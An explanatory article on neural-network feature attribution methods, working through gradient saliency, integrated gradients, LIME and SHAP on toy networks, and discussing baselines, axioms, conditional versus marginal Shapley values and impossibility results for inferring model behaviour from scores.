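# Why attribution scores may not show how a neural network reaches a prediction

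## Predictions, neurons and two kinds of explanation

Feature attribution methods explain a single prediction of a neural network by giving each part of the input, such as a pixel or a word, a score for how much it mattered to that prediction. For photographs, researchers usually draw the scores as a heatmap. Some methods score the network's internal units in the same way. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a younger field, try to work out what the network computes between input and output. Both fields offer "explanations", and a heatmap can sometimes serve as a rough sketch of the computation, but readers often assume that it does. A network can use a dog's snout in many different ways, for example, and the same bright patch on a heatmap is consistent with most of them.

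### How an input becomes a score

A neural network turns an input into a prediction through layers of simple arithmetic. Its basic part is the neuron, a hidden unit that outputs a single number for each input. The neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the total through a fixed function. In many image classifiers that function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps a positive total and replaces a negative one with zero: ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). The result is the neuron's activation on that input. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) say that an earlier neuron excites a later one when the weight between them is positive and inhibits it when the weight is negative.

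Take an invented network with two neurons and three inputs, which measure how strongly a photograph shows a snout, fur and a ball:

- face neuron = ReLU(2 × snout + fur − 1)
- ball neuron = ReLU(ball − snout)
- dog score = 3 × face neuron − 2 × ball neuron

A photograph of a dog next to a half-hidden ball might have snout = 1, fur = 1 and ball = 0.5. The face neuron's total is 2 + 1 − 1 = 2, so its activation is 2. The ball neuron's total is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so ReLU makes its activation 0. The dog score is therefore 3 × 2 − 2 × 0 = 6.

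The dog score is a logit, the raw output for one class. A classifier has one logit per class, and a final step called softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to 1. Trained networks have the same parts in far larger numbers. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) examines a network with eight layers that takes in photographs of 224 by 224 pixels and learned its weights from 1.3 million labelled images. Nobody chose those weights, so the neurons have no names like "face" and "ball".

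### Three questions about one prediction

Someone who asks why the network output "dog" may want to know which inputs mattered, which internal parts mattered, or what steps the network carried out. In the small network, these three questions have different answers.

Attribution methods were designed to answer the question about inputs. An attribution score is a number that credits an input feature or a neuron with part of one prediction. The simplest scores come from the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when an input or activation changes very slightly. For the dog photograph, the gradient of the dog score is 6 for the snout, 3 for the fur and 0 for the ball. Other methods compare the input with a baseline, a reference such as a black image. Here, a baseline of three zeros has a dog score of 0, so the method divides the 6-point difference in score among the inputs.

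Researchers usually find out which internal parts mattered by changing their activations. Ablation means replacing an activation with a fixed value, such as zero or its average over a dataset, and measuring the change in output. Setting the face neuron to zero lowers the dog score from 6 to 0, while setting the ball neuron to zero changes nothing because it was already at zero. Activation patching means replacing an activation with the value it takes on another input. On a photograph of a ball alone (snout 0, fur 0, ball 1), the ball neuron outputs 1. Copying that value into the network as it processes the dog photograph lowers the dog score from 6 to 4.

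Each measured change is a causal effect, but the two interventions produce different effects for the ball neuron. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call both interventions "activation patching", with zero and the average as possible replacement values. Separate names are useful because the measured effect depends so much on the replacement value.

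The steps here are the three lines of arithmetic above, but in a trained network somebody has to find them. A mechanistic account is a description, tested by intervention, of the intermediate quantities the network computes, where it computes them and how they combine. It often takes the form of a circuit, a subset of components and connections that supposedly carries out some behaviour. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review, describes the goal more ambitiously as translating a network's inner computations into algorithms people can understand.

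Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model does, as tested by intervention. Suppose someone claims that the face neuron is the whole circuit for the dog score. Covering the snout, so that snout = 0, reduces the face neuron's total to 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, so the dog score should be 0 if the claim is right. The score is actually −1, because the ball neuron, which the snout had been holding at zero, now outputs 0.5. The snout raises the dog score through the face neuron and also keeps the ball neuron at zero. Both the claim and the gradient of 6 leave out this second effect.

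Showing that a part matters is also not enough to show what it does. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish a component's causal relevance from its causal role, using an example from neuroscience. When experimenters briefly silence a certain song region in a zebra finch's brain, the singing breaks down at once, but if they destroy the region permanently, the singing suffers for a while and then recovers. The first result alone would make the region look indispensable. Both results together suggest that sudden silencing disrupts circuits downstream of the region, so the immediate damage is a poor guide to what the region itself contributes. Hu and colleagues add that even a correct list of roles would not explain how those roles depend on one another.

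### A heatmap on a dog's face

Zeiler and Fergus produced an early heatmap of this sort without using gradients. They slid a grey square across a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball and recorded the probability the network gave to the correct breed at each position. The probability dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face. The top label stayed "pomeranian" at most positions, but it changed to "tennis ball" when the face was covered and the ball was visible.

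This is good evidence on the question about inputs. Zeiler and Fergus asked whether the network locates the object or relies on the surrounding scene, and the face clearly mattered for this photograph.

The map shows much less about the steps, because several different mechanisms would put the drop in the same place. The network might assemble a dog's head from separate detectors for its parts. Olah and colleagues report this in InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google, where detectors for eyes, snout, fur and tongue feed into a dog head detector. The network might instead have one path for heads that face left and another for heads that face right. It might respond to a patch of fur with a dark spot in it, without representing a head at all. Or the face might work partly by suppressing a rival, as the snout does in the small network.

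The last possibility is hard to rule out from probabilities alone, because softmax lowers the probability of "pomeranian" if its own logit falls or if the logit for "tennis ball" rises. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used raw scores to generate artificial images typical of a class because an image can gain probability for one class merely by lowering the scores of the others. Measuring both logits while the square covers the Pomeranian's face would separate the two effects. Telling a head detector from a fur detector would require other tests, such as showing the network pictures of fur without a head, and checking which neurons feed the class score.

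Zeiler and Fergus tested two more photographs in the same experiment. For each, they picked out the feature map (one learned filter applied at every position of the image) with the strongest response in the top convolutional layer. In a photograph of a car, that map responded to text on the car, while the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel. In a scene with several objects, the strongest map responded to the faces, while the classifier was sensitive to the dog. They attribute this to the classifier using several feature maps at once. The three pictures are illustrative and can't be used to estimate how common the mismatch is, but they show that the strongest feature map in a trained network's layer can respond to a different part of the image from the one that decides the label.

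### Where the two traditions came from

Heatmaps took their modern form at the end of 2013, when papers by Zeiler and Fergus and by Simonyan and colleagues appeared about a month apart. Simonyan and colleagues started from a linear classifier, where the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, so they approximated it with a linear function near one image. The weights of that approximation are the gradient, which can be computed in a single backward pass through the network. They credited a 2010 paper with a similar technique.

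Their stated aim was to rank the pixels of an image by their influence on a class score. They also used the maps to locate objects in the localisation part of the 2013 ImageNet challenge, a contest in recognising objects in photographs. Their classifier's training labels named the objects but didn't mark their positions. They got 46.4% of the test images wrong, with five guesses allowed per image. The winner, which did train on positions, got 29.9% wrong. This is a respectable result for a by-product of a classifier, and they didn't need a theory of what the network does with the pixels to get it.

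The best-known later methods are LIME, from 2016, and SHAP and integrated gradients, both from 2017, which calculate scores in different ways. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes the earlier explanation methods in general as answers to the practical question of which parts of the input or representation influenced the output. This is useful because a developer can quickly learn, for example, that a classifier relies on the grass behind the animal. But according to the course notes in Bau Lab's *Week 7*, attribution shows what the model used, "not how it was processed internally".

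The circuits tradition dates from about 2020. In March of that year Olah and colleagues, then at OpenAI, argued that individual neurons, and even individual weights, were worth serious investigation. They hoped to read algorithms off the weights. In his slides from the same year, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah asks whether anyone can reverse engineer a neural network and remarks that interpretability research generally doesn't aim to. He proposes first understanding all the neurons correctly and then understanding the weights that connect them, two steps he calls "not at all easy".

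Barez and colleagues point to related work from the 1990s that described recurrent networks as finite-state automata. Recurrent networks process a sequence one item at a time, and finite-state automata are simple machines that move between a fixed set of states. *Zoom In* added a demanding standard of evidence for modern image networks. To argue that certain neurons in InceptionV1 detect curves, Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments. For one of them, they set the weights of a curve detector by hand, following their account of how it works, and found that the result largely mimicked the original neurons.

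This kind of work is slow. Olah and colleagues report thousands of hours spent on individual neurons, and Barez and colleagues warn that mechanistic explanations are often incomplete and scale poorly to large models and complex behaviour. Researchers did not design circuit analysis to explain a million predictions in a few hours. It is also a little unfair to criticise saliency maps for not showing an algorithm, since Simonyan and colleagues never claimed that they would. The problem arises when someone uses an attribution score to support a conclusion about the steps the network took.

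The two traditions also overlap more than their histories suggest. Researchers can compute attribution scores for neurons and connections as well as for pixels, and those who look for circuits often use these scores to choose which parts of the network to test. An unreliable score can therefore mislead researchers in both traditions.

### Two claims about scores

One claim is that a high score need not reveal the computation. The score can be correct, in that changing the input or neuron does change the output, but several different computations could produce that effect, as with the Pomeranian's face.

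The other claim is that a neuron with a low score or a low activation can still be relevant. In the small network, the ball neuron outputs 0 on the dog photograph, and its average activation over a dataset of mostly dogs would be close to zero. A researcher who kept only the most active neurons would drop it. Yet patching it changes the dog score by 2, and without it the researcher could not correctly predict what happens when the snout disappears. Hu and colleagues cite earlier work that gives some reason to expect the same in trained networks. In that work, a unit's selectivity (how specifically it responds to one kind of input) was sometimes a poor predictor of how much the network's performance depended on that unit.

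An invented network with hand-picked weights proves only that such cases are possible. How often they occur in trained networks, and how inaccurate a given method is on them, depend on exactly what the method calculates.

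## What gradient saliency, integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP compute

Gradient saliency, integrated gradients (IG), LIME and SHAP each take one prediction and return a number for every input. The numbers can differ even on a function as small as this one:

f(x1, x2) = min(1, x1 + x2)

The function f(x1, x2) = min(1, x1 + x2) behaves like an alarm connected to two smoke detectors, either of which can set it off at full volume. Each input is 1 if its detector finds smoke and 0 if it doesn't, so f is 0 if neither detector finds smoke and 1 if one or both do. The prediction to explain is f(1, 1) = 1, with (0, 0) as the baseline. The function can also be written as 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), which is a neural network with one hidden neuron. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) used this network to show what gradients can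 miss.

### Gradients

Gradient saliency uses the gradient itself as the score, so it measures how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in one input:

score of xᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ, computed at the input x

Simonyan and colleagues also interpreted a large gradient as marking a pixel that needs to change very little to affect the class score a lot. At (1, 1), the inputs add up to 2, well past the point where f stops rising, so a tiny change to either one doesn't change f, and both gradients are 0.

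According to *SmoothGrad* (2017), raw gradient maps for photographs are also typically noisy and only roughly match the regions a person would pick out.

A common variant multiplies the gradient by the input:

score of xᵢ = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

For a linear model, this is the coefficient times the feature value, which practitioners already inspect when they debug such models. For a deep network, *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes it as a first-order approximation of the change in output from setting the input to zero. This is how much the output would fall if the input dropped to zero and the slope stayed the same throughout. For the alarm, it is 1 × 0 = 0 for each detector.

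That estimate is exact when one detector goes to zero, since f(0, 1) = 1. When both go to zero, it still predicts no change, but the alarm goes silent. The estimate can also be far too large. Shrikumar and colleagues consider a single neuron, ReLU(x − 10). When x is slightly above 10, the output is almost 0 but the gradient is 1, so gradient times input gives x a score slightly above 10.

### Saturation and integrated gradients

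The alarm is saturated at (1, 1), meaning that its output no longer responds to inputs that helped produce it. Deleting one input at a time doesn't solve this, because the other detector is enough to keep the output the same. Shrikumar and colleagues point out that perturbation methods of this kind can also underestimate the importance of such features.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a case with one input, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). Between the baseline x = 0 and the input x = 2 the output rises from 0 to 1, and x is the only thing that could have raised it. The gradient at x = 2 is nevertheless 0. They proposed IG to deal with this. Instead of taking the gradient only at the input, IG collects it along the whole straight line from the baseline b to the input x:

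score of xᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (b + α(x − b)) dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, so the integral is the average gradient along the line. In practice, a program averages the gradients at evenly spaced points on the line and multiplies the result by the difference between the input and its baseline. Each input's score measures how much of the change in output that input accounts for when all inputs move together in a straight line.

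For the alarm, both inputs equal α at every point of the path, so their sum is 2α. Each gradient is 1 until α reaches 0.5 and 0 afterwards, which averages to 0.5. Each input moves a distance of 1, so each detector gets a score of 0.5. With only 20 steps, the gradient is 1 at nine of the points, and each detector gets 0.45, for a total of 0.9. With 100 steps, the total is 0.98. Comparing the total with f(1, 1) − f(0, 0) = 1, which the scores should add up to, makes the error easy to notice. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend this check and find that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the approximation within 5%.

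For the dog network from the previous section, gradient times input gives 6 to the snout, 3 to the fur and 0 to the ball, a total of 9 for an output of 6. On IG's path from a baseline of zeros, the face neuron outputs 0 for the first third. IG's scores are therefore two thirds as large, at 4, 2 and 0, and add up to the output of 6.

Shrikumar and colleagues' own remedy, DeepLIFT, works backwards through the network using finite changes from the baseline instead of gradients. It also gives each detector 0.5, but its scores can differ between two networks that compute the same function.

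### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) needs no gradients and works on any model that someone can run. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe a procedure with five steps:

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as words or patches of an image.
2. Make many copies of the input with random parts switched off, for instance by deleting words or greying out patches.
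3. Run the model on every copy.
4. Give each copy z a weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ is the width of the kernel, as they call this weighting function.
5. Fit a linear model g that minimises the weighted squared error, Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))². Its coefficients are the scores.

A part's LIME score is its weight in a linear model. This model is fitted to imitate the network as closely as possible on altered copies of the input, with the copies most similar to the original counting most. LIME also limits how many parts can receive a score, so that a person can understand the result.

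The alarm's input has only four on/off copies. The alarm outputs 0 when both detectors are off and 1 on the other three copies. If the copies are weighted equally, the average output is 1 when x1 is on and 0.5 when it is off, so the coefficient of x1 is the difference, 0.5. The coefficient of x2 is also 0.5.

A narrower kernel lowers the coefficients. If D² counts the detectors that are off and σ = 1, a copy with one detector off has weight 0.37, the copy with both off has weight 0.14, and each coefficient drops to 0.27. At σ = 0.5, each is below 0.02. The coefficients tend to 0 as σ shrinks because the only copy in which the alarm is silent gets less and less weight.

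These figures assume that g has a constant term. Ribeiro and colleagues write their linear model without one, which forces it to output 0 when everything is off. The coefficients would then be 2/3 with equal weights and tend to 1/2 as the kernel narrows. Whether LIME gives the detectors any credit therefore depends on whether g has a constant term, which few users would think to report.

The linear model can also fit badly. With equal weights and a constant, it outputs 1.25 at (1, 1), where the alarm outputs 1. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear model if the network curves sharply even near the input, and they suggest measuring the fit on the samples and showing it to the user. Some behaviour also can't be explained with a given choice of parts. For example, switching patches on and off will not reveal that a model labels images "retro" because they are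 sepia-toned.

### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based SHAP on the Shapley value, a rule from 1953 for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. The inputs are the players and the prediction is the payoff. A coalition S is a set of inputs that keep their actual values, and v(S) is the output when only those inputs are present. With M inputs, the score is:

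score of xᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain input i. You can get the same number by adding the inputs one at a time in every possible order, recording how much the output changes when input i is added, and averaging those changes over all the orders. This average is the SHAP score of input i.

Suppose an absent detector has its baseline value of 0. If we add x1 first, the output rises from 0 to 1 and x1 gets all the credit. If we add x2 first, adding x1 changes nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives x1 a score of 0.5, and by symmetry x2 also gets 0.5.

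The number of coalitions doubles with each extra input, so nobody can evaluate all of them for a photograph. Kernel SHAP, one of Lundberg and Lee's approximations, samples coalitions and fits a linear model as LIME does, but with weights that make the coefficients equal the Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee note that LIME's weights are heuristic. Their own weights become infinite when every input is present or every input is absent, so the linear model must match the output exactly in those two cases. For the alarm, this means the constant must be 0 and the two coefficients must add up to 1. The two copies with one detector on have the same weight and the same output, so each coefficient is 0.5.

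### Why 0 and 0.5 are both correct

Removing one detector changes the alarm's output by 0, and removing both changes it by 1. A score of 0 for each detector is useful for checking whether the alarm would still sound if one failed. For dividing the credit for the sound, 0.5 each is the obvious choice, because the total is 1 and the detectors are interchangeable. LIME's scores move from 0 towards 0.5 as its kernel gives more weight to the removal of both detectors.

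Switching a detector fully on or off changes the output by either 0 or 1, so its score of 0.5 does not predict the effect of switching it. IG and SHAP also assign 0.5 to each input of the plain average (x1 + x2)/2 at (1, 1), but there removing one input does lower the output by 0.5.

Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026) name the options in *GRANITE*. The pure effect of an input is its effect when it alone is present, and the full effect is its effect when all the others are present too. For each smoke detector, the pure effect is 1 and the full effect is 0. The Shapley value, which they call a partial effect, lies between the two. All three are equal when inputs do not interact, so in a linear model the choice between them does not change the scores.

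### What the axioms are for

Sundararajan and colleagues stated axioms, properties that any reasonable attribution score should have, and then looked for a method that satisfies them. They took this approach because they could not find an experiment that isolates the faults of an attribution method. If someone deletes the highest-scoring pixels and the class score falls, those pixels may have mattered, or the damaged image may be unlike anything in the training data.

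Completeness requires the scores to add up to f(x) − f(b), which puts them in the same units as the output. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) explains that a score's size and sign then show how much an input raised or lowered the output. This matters most when people use the output as a quantity. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that sets insurance premiums. IG satisfies completeness by the fundamental theorem of calculus, because integrating the gradient along a path from b to x gives the total change in f. Raw gradients do not satisfy it, and for the alarm they add up to 0 instead of 1.

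Linearity applies when a model's output is a weighted sum of other models' outputs. If a network's output is the average of two other networks' outputs, its scores should be the average of their scores. Doubling every output should double every score.

Sensitivity has two requirements. First, if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and the outputs differ, that feature must get a nonzero score. The gradient fails this requirement in the one-input example above. Second, any input on which the function does not depend must get a score of zero. Many papers call the second requirement the dummy axiom.

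Lundberg and Lee require a different set of three properties. The scores must satisfy their version of completeness, an absent input must get no credit, and an input's score must not fall when a change to the model leaves that input's contribution to every coalition the same or larger. They show that, for a given definition of v(S), only Shapley values have all three properties.

Completeness alone would allow scores of 10 and −9 for the alarm. Adding symmetry, which requires equal scores for interchangeable inputs with equal values and baselines, leaves only 0.5 each, which is why IG and SHAP agree here. The two methods can disagree when the inputs differ. For min(x1, x2) at (1, 3) with a baseline of zeros, IG gives all the credit to x1, the smaller input, while the Shapley value gives each input half. Both methods satisfy the axioms, and Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for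 one result over the other "somewhat subjective".

Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that only path methods, which collect gradients along some route from baseline to input, satisfy implementation invariance, completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom all at once. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, showed that the claim is false as it stands. It relies on a cost-sharing theorem which assumes that higher demand never lowers the total cost, but a network's output can fall when an input rises. The claim holds with an added axiom that no score may be negative if the function never decreases on the way from baseline to input. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn later found several sets of axioms that single out integrated gradients. Other sets single out the Shapley value, so a uniqueness theorem favours a method only if one accepts its axioms.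 None of these axioms concerns the steps inside the network, and Sundararajan and colleagues write that they have not addressed "the logic employed by the network".

### Choosing a baseline

The alarm's IG scores also depend on the baseline, even when the function and the input stay the same. If the baseline is (0, 1), with one detector already on, the output there is already 1, so there is no change to attribute and IG gives 0 to both inputs. If the baseline is (0.5, 0), the output rises by 0.5, and IG gives 1/6 to x1 and 1/3 to x2.

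For images, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black picture as the baseline. They say a baseline should score near zero and carry no signal of its own. A near-zero score is not enough, because a tiny, carefully designed change to a photograph of a microscope can bring its "elephant" score to zero. If that photograph were the baseline, the attributions would partly describe the microscope.

With a black baseline, the factor (xᵢ − bᵢ) is zero for every black pixel, so those pixels get an attribution of zero however the network uses them. Lundstrom and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises a blackbird, where the bird's black pixels would get no attribution. One tutorial they cite averages the results for a black and a white baseline.

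Shrikumar and colleagues suggest choosing a reference input by deciding what to measure differences against. For handwritten digits they use black, the background color of the images. For DNA they use either the typical frequency of each letter or shuffled copies of the sequence, averaging the scores over the copies.

A dataset's average, used as a baseline, can be an input that never occurs. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) applies IG to a model of the Lorenz-63 system, three equations whose solution circles two lobes. With the average state as the baseline, every variable receives a small attribution near the centre, where the input is close to the baseline. The paper considers an explicit baseline an advantage because it makes clear what question is being asked, but warns that using a state the system never reaches may be a problem.

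SHAP usually compares a prediction with the average output over a dataset, which is not the same as the output for the average input. Suppose the alarm's four on/off states are equally common and the detectors are independent. The average output is then 0.75. When both detectors are on, the output is 1, and SHAP divides the difference of 0.25 equally, giving each detector 0.125. The average input is (0.5, 0.5), where the alarm already outputs 1. Lundberg and Lee allow average inputs as a further shortcut, but only when they assume the model is linear.

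*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports scores for IG and Guided IG, a variant that takes a different path, with three baselines. The scores come from a benchmark called DiffID (higher is better), run on 500 ImageNet images and one network. With an all-zero baseline, IG scored 0.156 and Guided IG 0.254. With an average-colour image, they scored 0.272 and 0.332. With a blurred copy of the photograph, IG scored higher, at 0.304 against 0.288. Results from one network can't support a general ranking, but they show that a comparison of these methods is incomplete unless it states the baseline.

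Other researchers average over many baselines. *FRInGe* (2026) traces this to the idea that each baseline represents a missing input differently, and describes Expected Gradients, which averages IG over baselines from the training data. Averaging makes the scores more stable, but it replaces one clear comparison with an average of many, and someone still has to choose the data that supplies the baselines.

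### An input the model never uses

SHAP requires another decision about missing inputs. A network can't run with a blank, so something has to fill it. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as a conditional expectation, the average output over cases in which the inputs in S have the values they have here:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

SHAP computes Shapley values from the model's expected output given the values of a subset S of the inputs. This expectation is hard to compute, so SHAP approximates it by treating the inputs as independent. The inputs in S keep their values and the others take values from the dataset, whether or not the combination makes sense. Researchers call scores based on the exact expectation conditional Shapley values and scores based on the approximation marginal Shapley values.

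*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows the difference with a tiny model, f(x1, x2) = x1. In the data, x2 always equals x1, and the values 0 and 1 are equally likely. The model outputs 1 for the input (1, 1) and 0.5 on average, so the scores for x1 and x2 must add up to 0.5.

| Inputs kept | v(S), independent replacement | v(S), conditional expectation |
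|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x1 only | 1 | 1 |
| x2 only | 0.5 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

With independent replacement, x1 adds 0.5 whether it joins first or second, and x2 never adds anything, so their scores are 0.5 and 0. With conditional expectations, x2 = 1 implies x1 = 1, so whichever input joins first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing. Averaged over the two orders, each input scores 0.25, so x2 gets half the credit even though the model never uses it.

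Janzing and colleagues note that the dummy axiom, which Shapley values are supposed to satisfy, applies to v and not to f. Under conditional expectations, v depends on whether x2 is known even though f does not depend on x2, so this result only looks like a breach of the axiom.

They prefer independent replacement on causal grounds. They argue that an attribution score should describe how the numbers fed into the model affect its output, regardless of what causes what in the outside world. Changing the x2 value fed into the model doesn't change x1, so the inputs that aren't held fixed should keep their usual joint distribution. On this view, Lundberg and Lee's approximation was right, and trying to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional version more accurately is a mistake.

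The main objection to independent replacement is that it runs the model on inputs that never occur in the data, here (1, 0) and (0, 1). This is harmless for f = x1, but a trained network may output anything on such inputs. *shapr* (2025), which presents software for conditional Shapley values, argues that a model's output on these inputs has little practical relevance and that marginal values can mislead when inputs depend strongly on each other. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) argues that the choice depends on the purpose, and that conditional values are suited to finding which features carry information about the prediction rather than the effect of intervening on them.

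*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes marginal Shapley values as "true to the model" and conditional ones as "true to the data". If a lending model takes postcode and ethnicity as inputs but ignores ethnicity, then ethnicity gets a marginal score of zero. It may still get a sizeable conditional score if it is correlated with postcode, which the model does use. A developer looking for a fault in the model needs to know that it ignores ethnicity, while an auditor may care more that its decisions still correlate with ethnicity.

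Janzing and colleagues have the better argument if the goal is to learn what the model does with its inputs. In the copied-feature example, models that use only x1, only x2 or the average of both all get conditional scores of 0.25 and 0.25. Their marginal scores differ, but computing those scores requires running the models on inputs that would never occur.

Practitioners have not settled on either version. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) notes that the most widely used software uses the marginal version, while *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts gave the highest clarity ratings to a variant that draws each missing input separately, although this makes impossible combinations even more common. Readers cannot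 tell from the label "SHAP value" alone whether a credited input affects the model at all.

A third approach uses knowledge of which inputs influence which others. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) credits a feature with its total effect on the prediction, including the part that travels through other features. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for IG. In their setting, a protein called a transcription factor regulates a target gene, and ordinary IG tends to rank the gene above the factor. Their method passes credit back to the factor even if the model never uses it, which deliberately violates the dummy axiom. On simulated data with known causes, its rankings matched the true effects better than those of the other methods they compared. The method needs a diagram of causes, which biologists sometimes have but which would be very hard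 to draw for the pixels of a photograph. Michiels and colleagues accept that accounting for dependence is contested, and recommend it when the goal is to understand the process that generated the data.

### When methods disagree

Differences like these are common in practice. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, report that Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. A correlation of 1 would mean that two methods ranked the features in the same order. Changing a single method's settings can also change its scores. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a paper on flood detection from radar images, notes that scores computed by covering parts of an image depend on how those parts are covered.

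Herbinger and colleagues trace disagreement between attribution scores to interactions between inputs, as in the alarm example, and dependence between inputs, as in the copied-feature example. They use the model 3·x1·x2 + x3 + 2·x4, where x2 is +1 or −1 with equal probability and x4 tends to follow x3. The scores for x1 differ because it interacts with x2 in the term 3·x1·x2. At x1 = x2 = 1, the pure effect of x1 is 0, since the two signs of x2 cancel out, while its full effect is 3 and its Shapley value is 1.5. The conditional version gives x4 some of x3's credit because the two inputs are dependent, and the marginal version doesn't.

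They address this by dividing the data into regions where both problems are small. Among cases with x2 = 1, every method gives x1 an effect of 3·x1. The alarm can be divided in the same way. Where x1 + x2 is below 1, its output is x1 + x2, and gradient times input, IG and SHAP with the zero baseline all give each input a score equal to its value.

IG and SHAP can disagree even when they use the same baseline, and the disagreement can be informative. In the dog network, IG from a baseline of zeros gave 4 to the snout, 2 to the fur and 0 to the ball. The Shapley values from that baseline are 5, 1.5 and −0.5. On IG's straight path, the snout always outweighs the ball, so the ball neuron never becomes active. Some of SHAP's coalitions contain the ball without the snout, and in those the ball lowers the dog score. The snout also gets extra credit for preventing this. A user who saw only the IG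 scores would not learn that the ball can count against "dog".

Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which of two methods is correct is usually ill-posed, because each method depends on its own choices about what counts as a missing input, which baseline to use and which path or perturbations to follow. They want studies to report those choices along with the heatmap. That seems right for exact scores, but some disagreements are errors, such as an IG total of 0.9 when completeness requires 1. A linear model provides a quick test. With the same baseline and independent replacement, IG, SHAP and the gradient times the input's change from the baseline must all equal the input's coefficient times that change, so any difference between them indicates a mistake in the calculation.

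## What an attribution score lets one infer about a model's behaviour

A score can pass every check on the calculation and still mislead someone who uses it to predict what the model will do. Take two models with a single input x, a baseline of 0 and a prediction to explain at x = 1:

- f(x) = x
- g(x) = 2 × ReLU(x) − 4 × ReLU(x − 0.75)

The second model, g, is a network with two hidden neurons. Its output rises to 1.5 at x = 0.75 and falls back to 1 at x = 1. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so by completeness the only score must be 1 for each model. IG calculates this score for g by averaging a slope of 2 over three quarters of the path and a slope of −2 over the last quarter. SHAP calculates it by subtracting the output without x from the output with x.

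At x = 1, however, f has a slope of +1 and g has a slope of −2. If x were an applicant's savings and the output a credit rating, saving a little more would raise the rating under f but lower it under g, even though a score of 1 would seem to imply that saving more helps.

### No better than a coin

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that this problem is general. Their theorem covers every method that is complete and linear, including IG and SHAP. It assumes a moderately rich class of models, meaning roughly that a model's output can change near the input and compensate elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet this condition. For such a class, the scores can fail to improve on random guessing about the model's behaviour.

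Inferring a model's behaviour from attribution scores can be treated as a hypothesis test. The user sees the scores and chooses between two hypotheses, such as "a small increase in x raises the output" and "a small increase in x lowers it". Two rates describe how good a decision rule is: how often it answers "raises" when that is true, and how often it answers "lowers" when that is true. A perfect rule's rates add up to 2. Someone who ignores the scores and answers "raises" with probability p has rates of p and 1 − p, which add up to 1.

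Now suppose the user looks at the score. Since f and g have the same score, any rule based on it must give the answer "raises" with the same probability p for both. The rule is correct for f with probability p and for g with probability 1 − p, so these probabilities again sum to 1. No rule based on the score can guarantee a higher sum for a class that contains both models.

With many inputs, one might hope that the other scores would give the difference away. They don't have to. Take any model and add a bump, a term that depends on one input only, equals zero at that input's baseline and at its actual value, and slopes steeply at the actual value. By completeness the bump's scores add up to 0, and IG and SHAP give nothing to inputs that the bump ignores, so all its scores are 0. By linearity the model with the bump has exactly the same scores as the model without it. A steep enough bump reverses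 the effect of a small change in that input. (When SHAP uses a dataset as its reference, the bump's average over the dataset has to be zero instead of its value at one baseline, which is also easy to arrange.)

The theorem applies to several uses of attribution scores, including describing a model's behaviour near an input, finding spurious features (cues that predict the label only by accident) and recourse (advising someone on how to get a different decision). But it is a worst-case result, showing that a class contains models on which the inference fails. It does not establish how often training produces such models.

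The impossibility result also does not apply to some methods and questions. Raw gradients are not complete, and for f and g they directly show how the output responds to small changes. In experiments on eight datasets in the 2022 preprint of *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, the gradient succeeded on a very local task. But the gradient of g at x = 1 is a poor guide to larger changes. It suggests that lowering x to 0 would raise the output by 2, when the output actually falls by 1. The IG score gives that change correctly.

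### Simpler models, more informative scores

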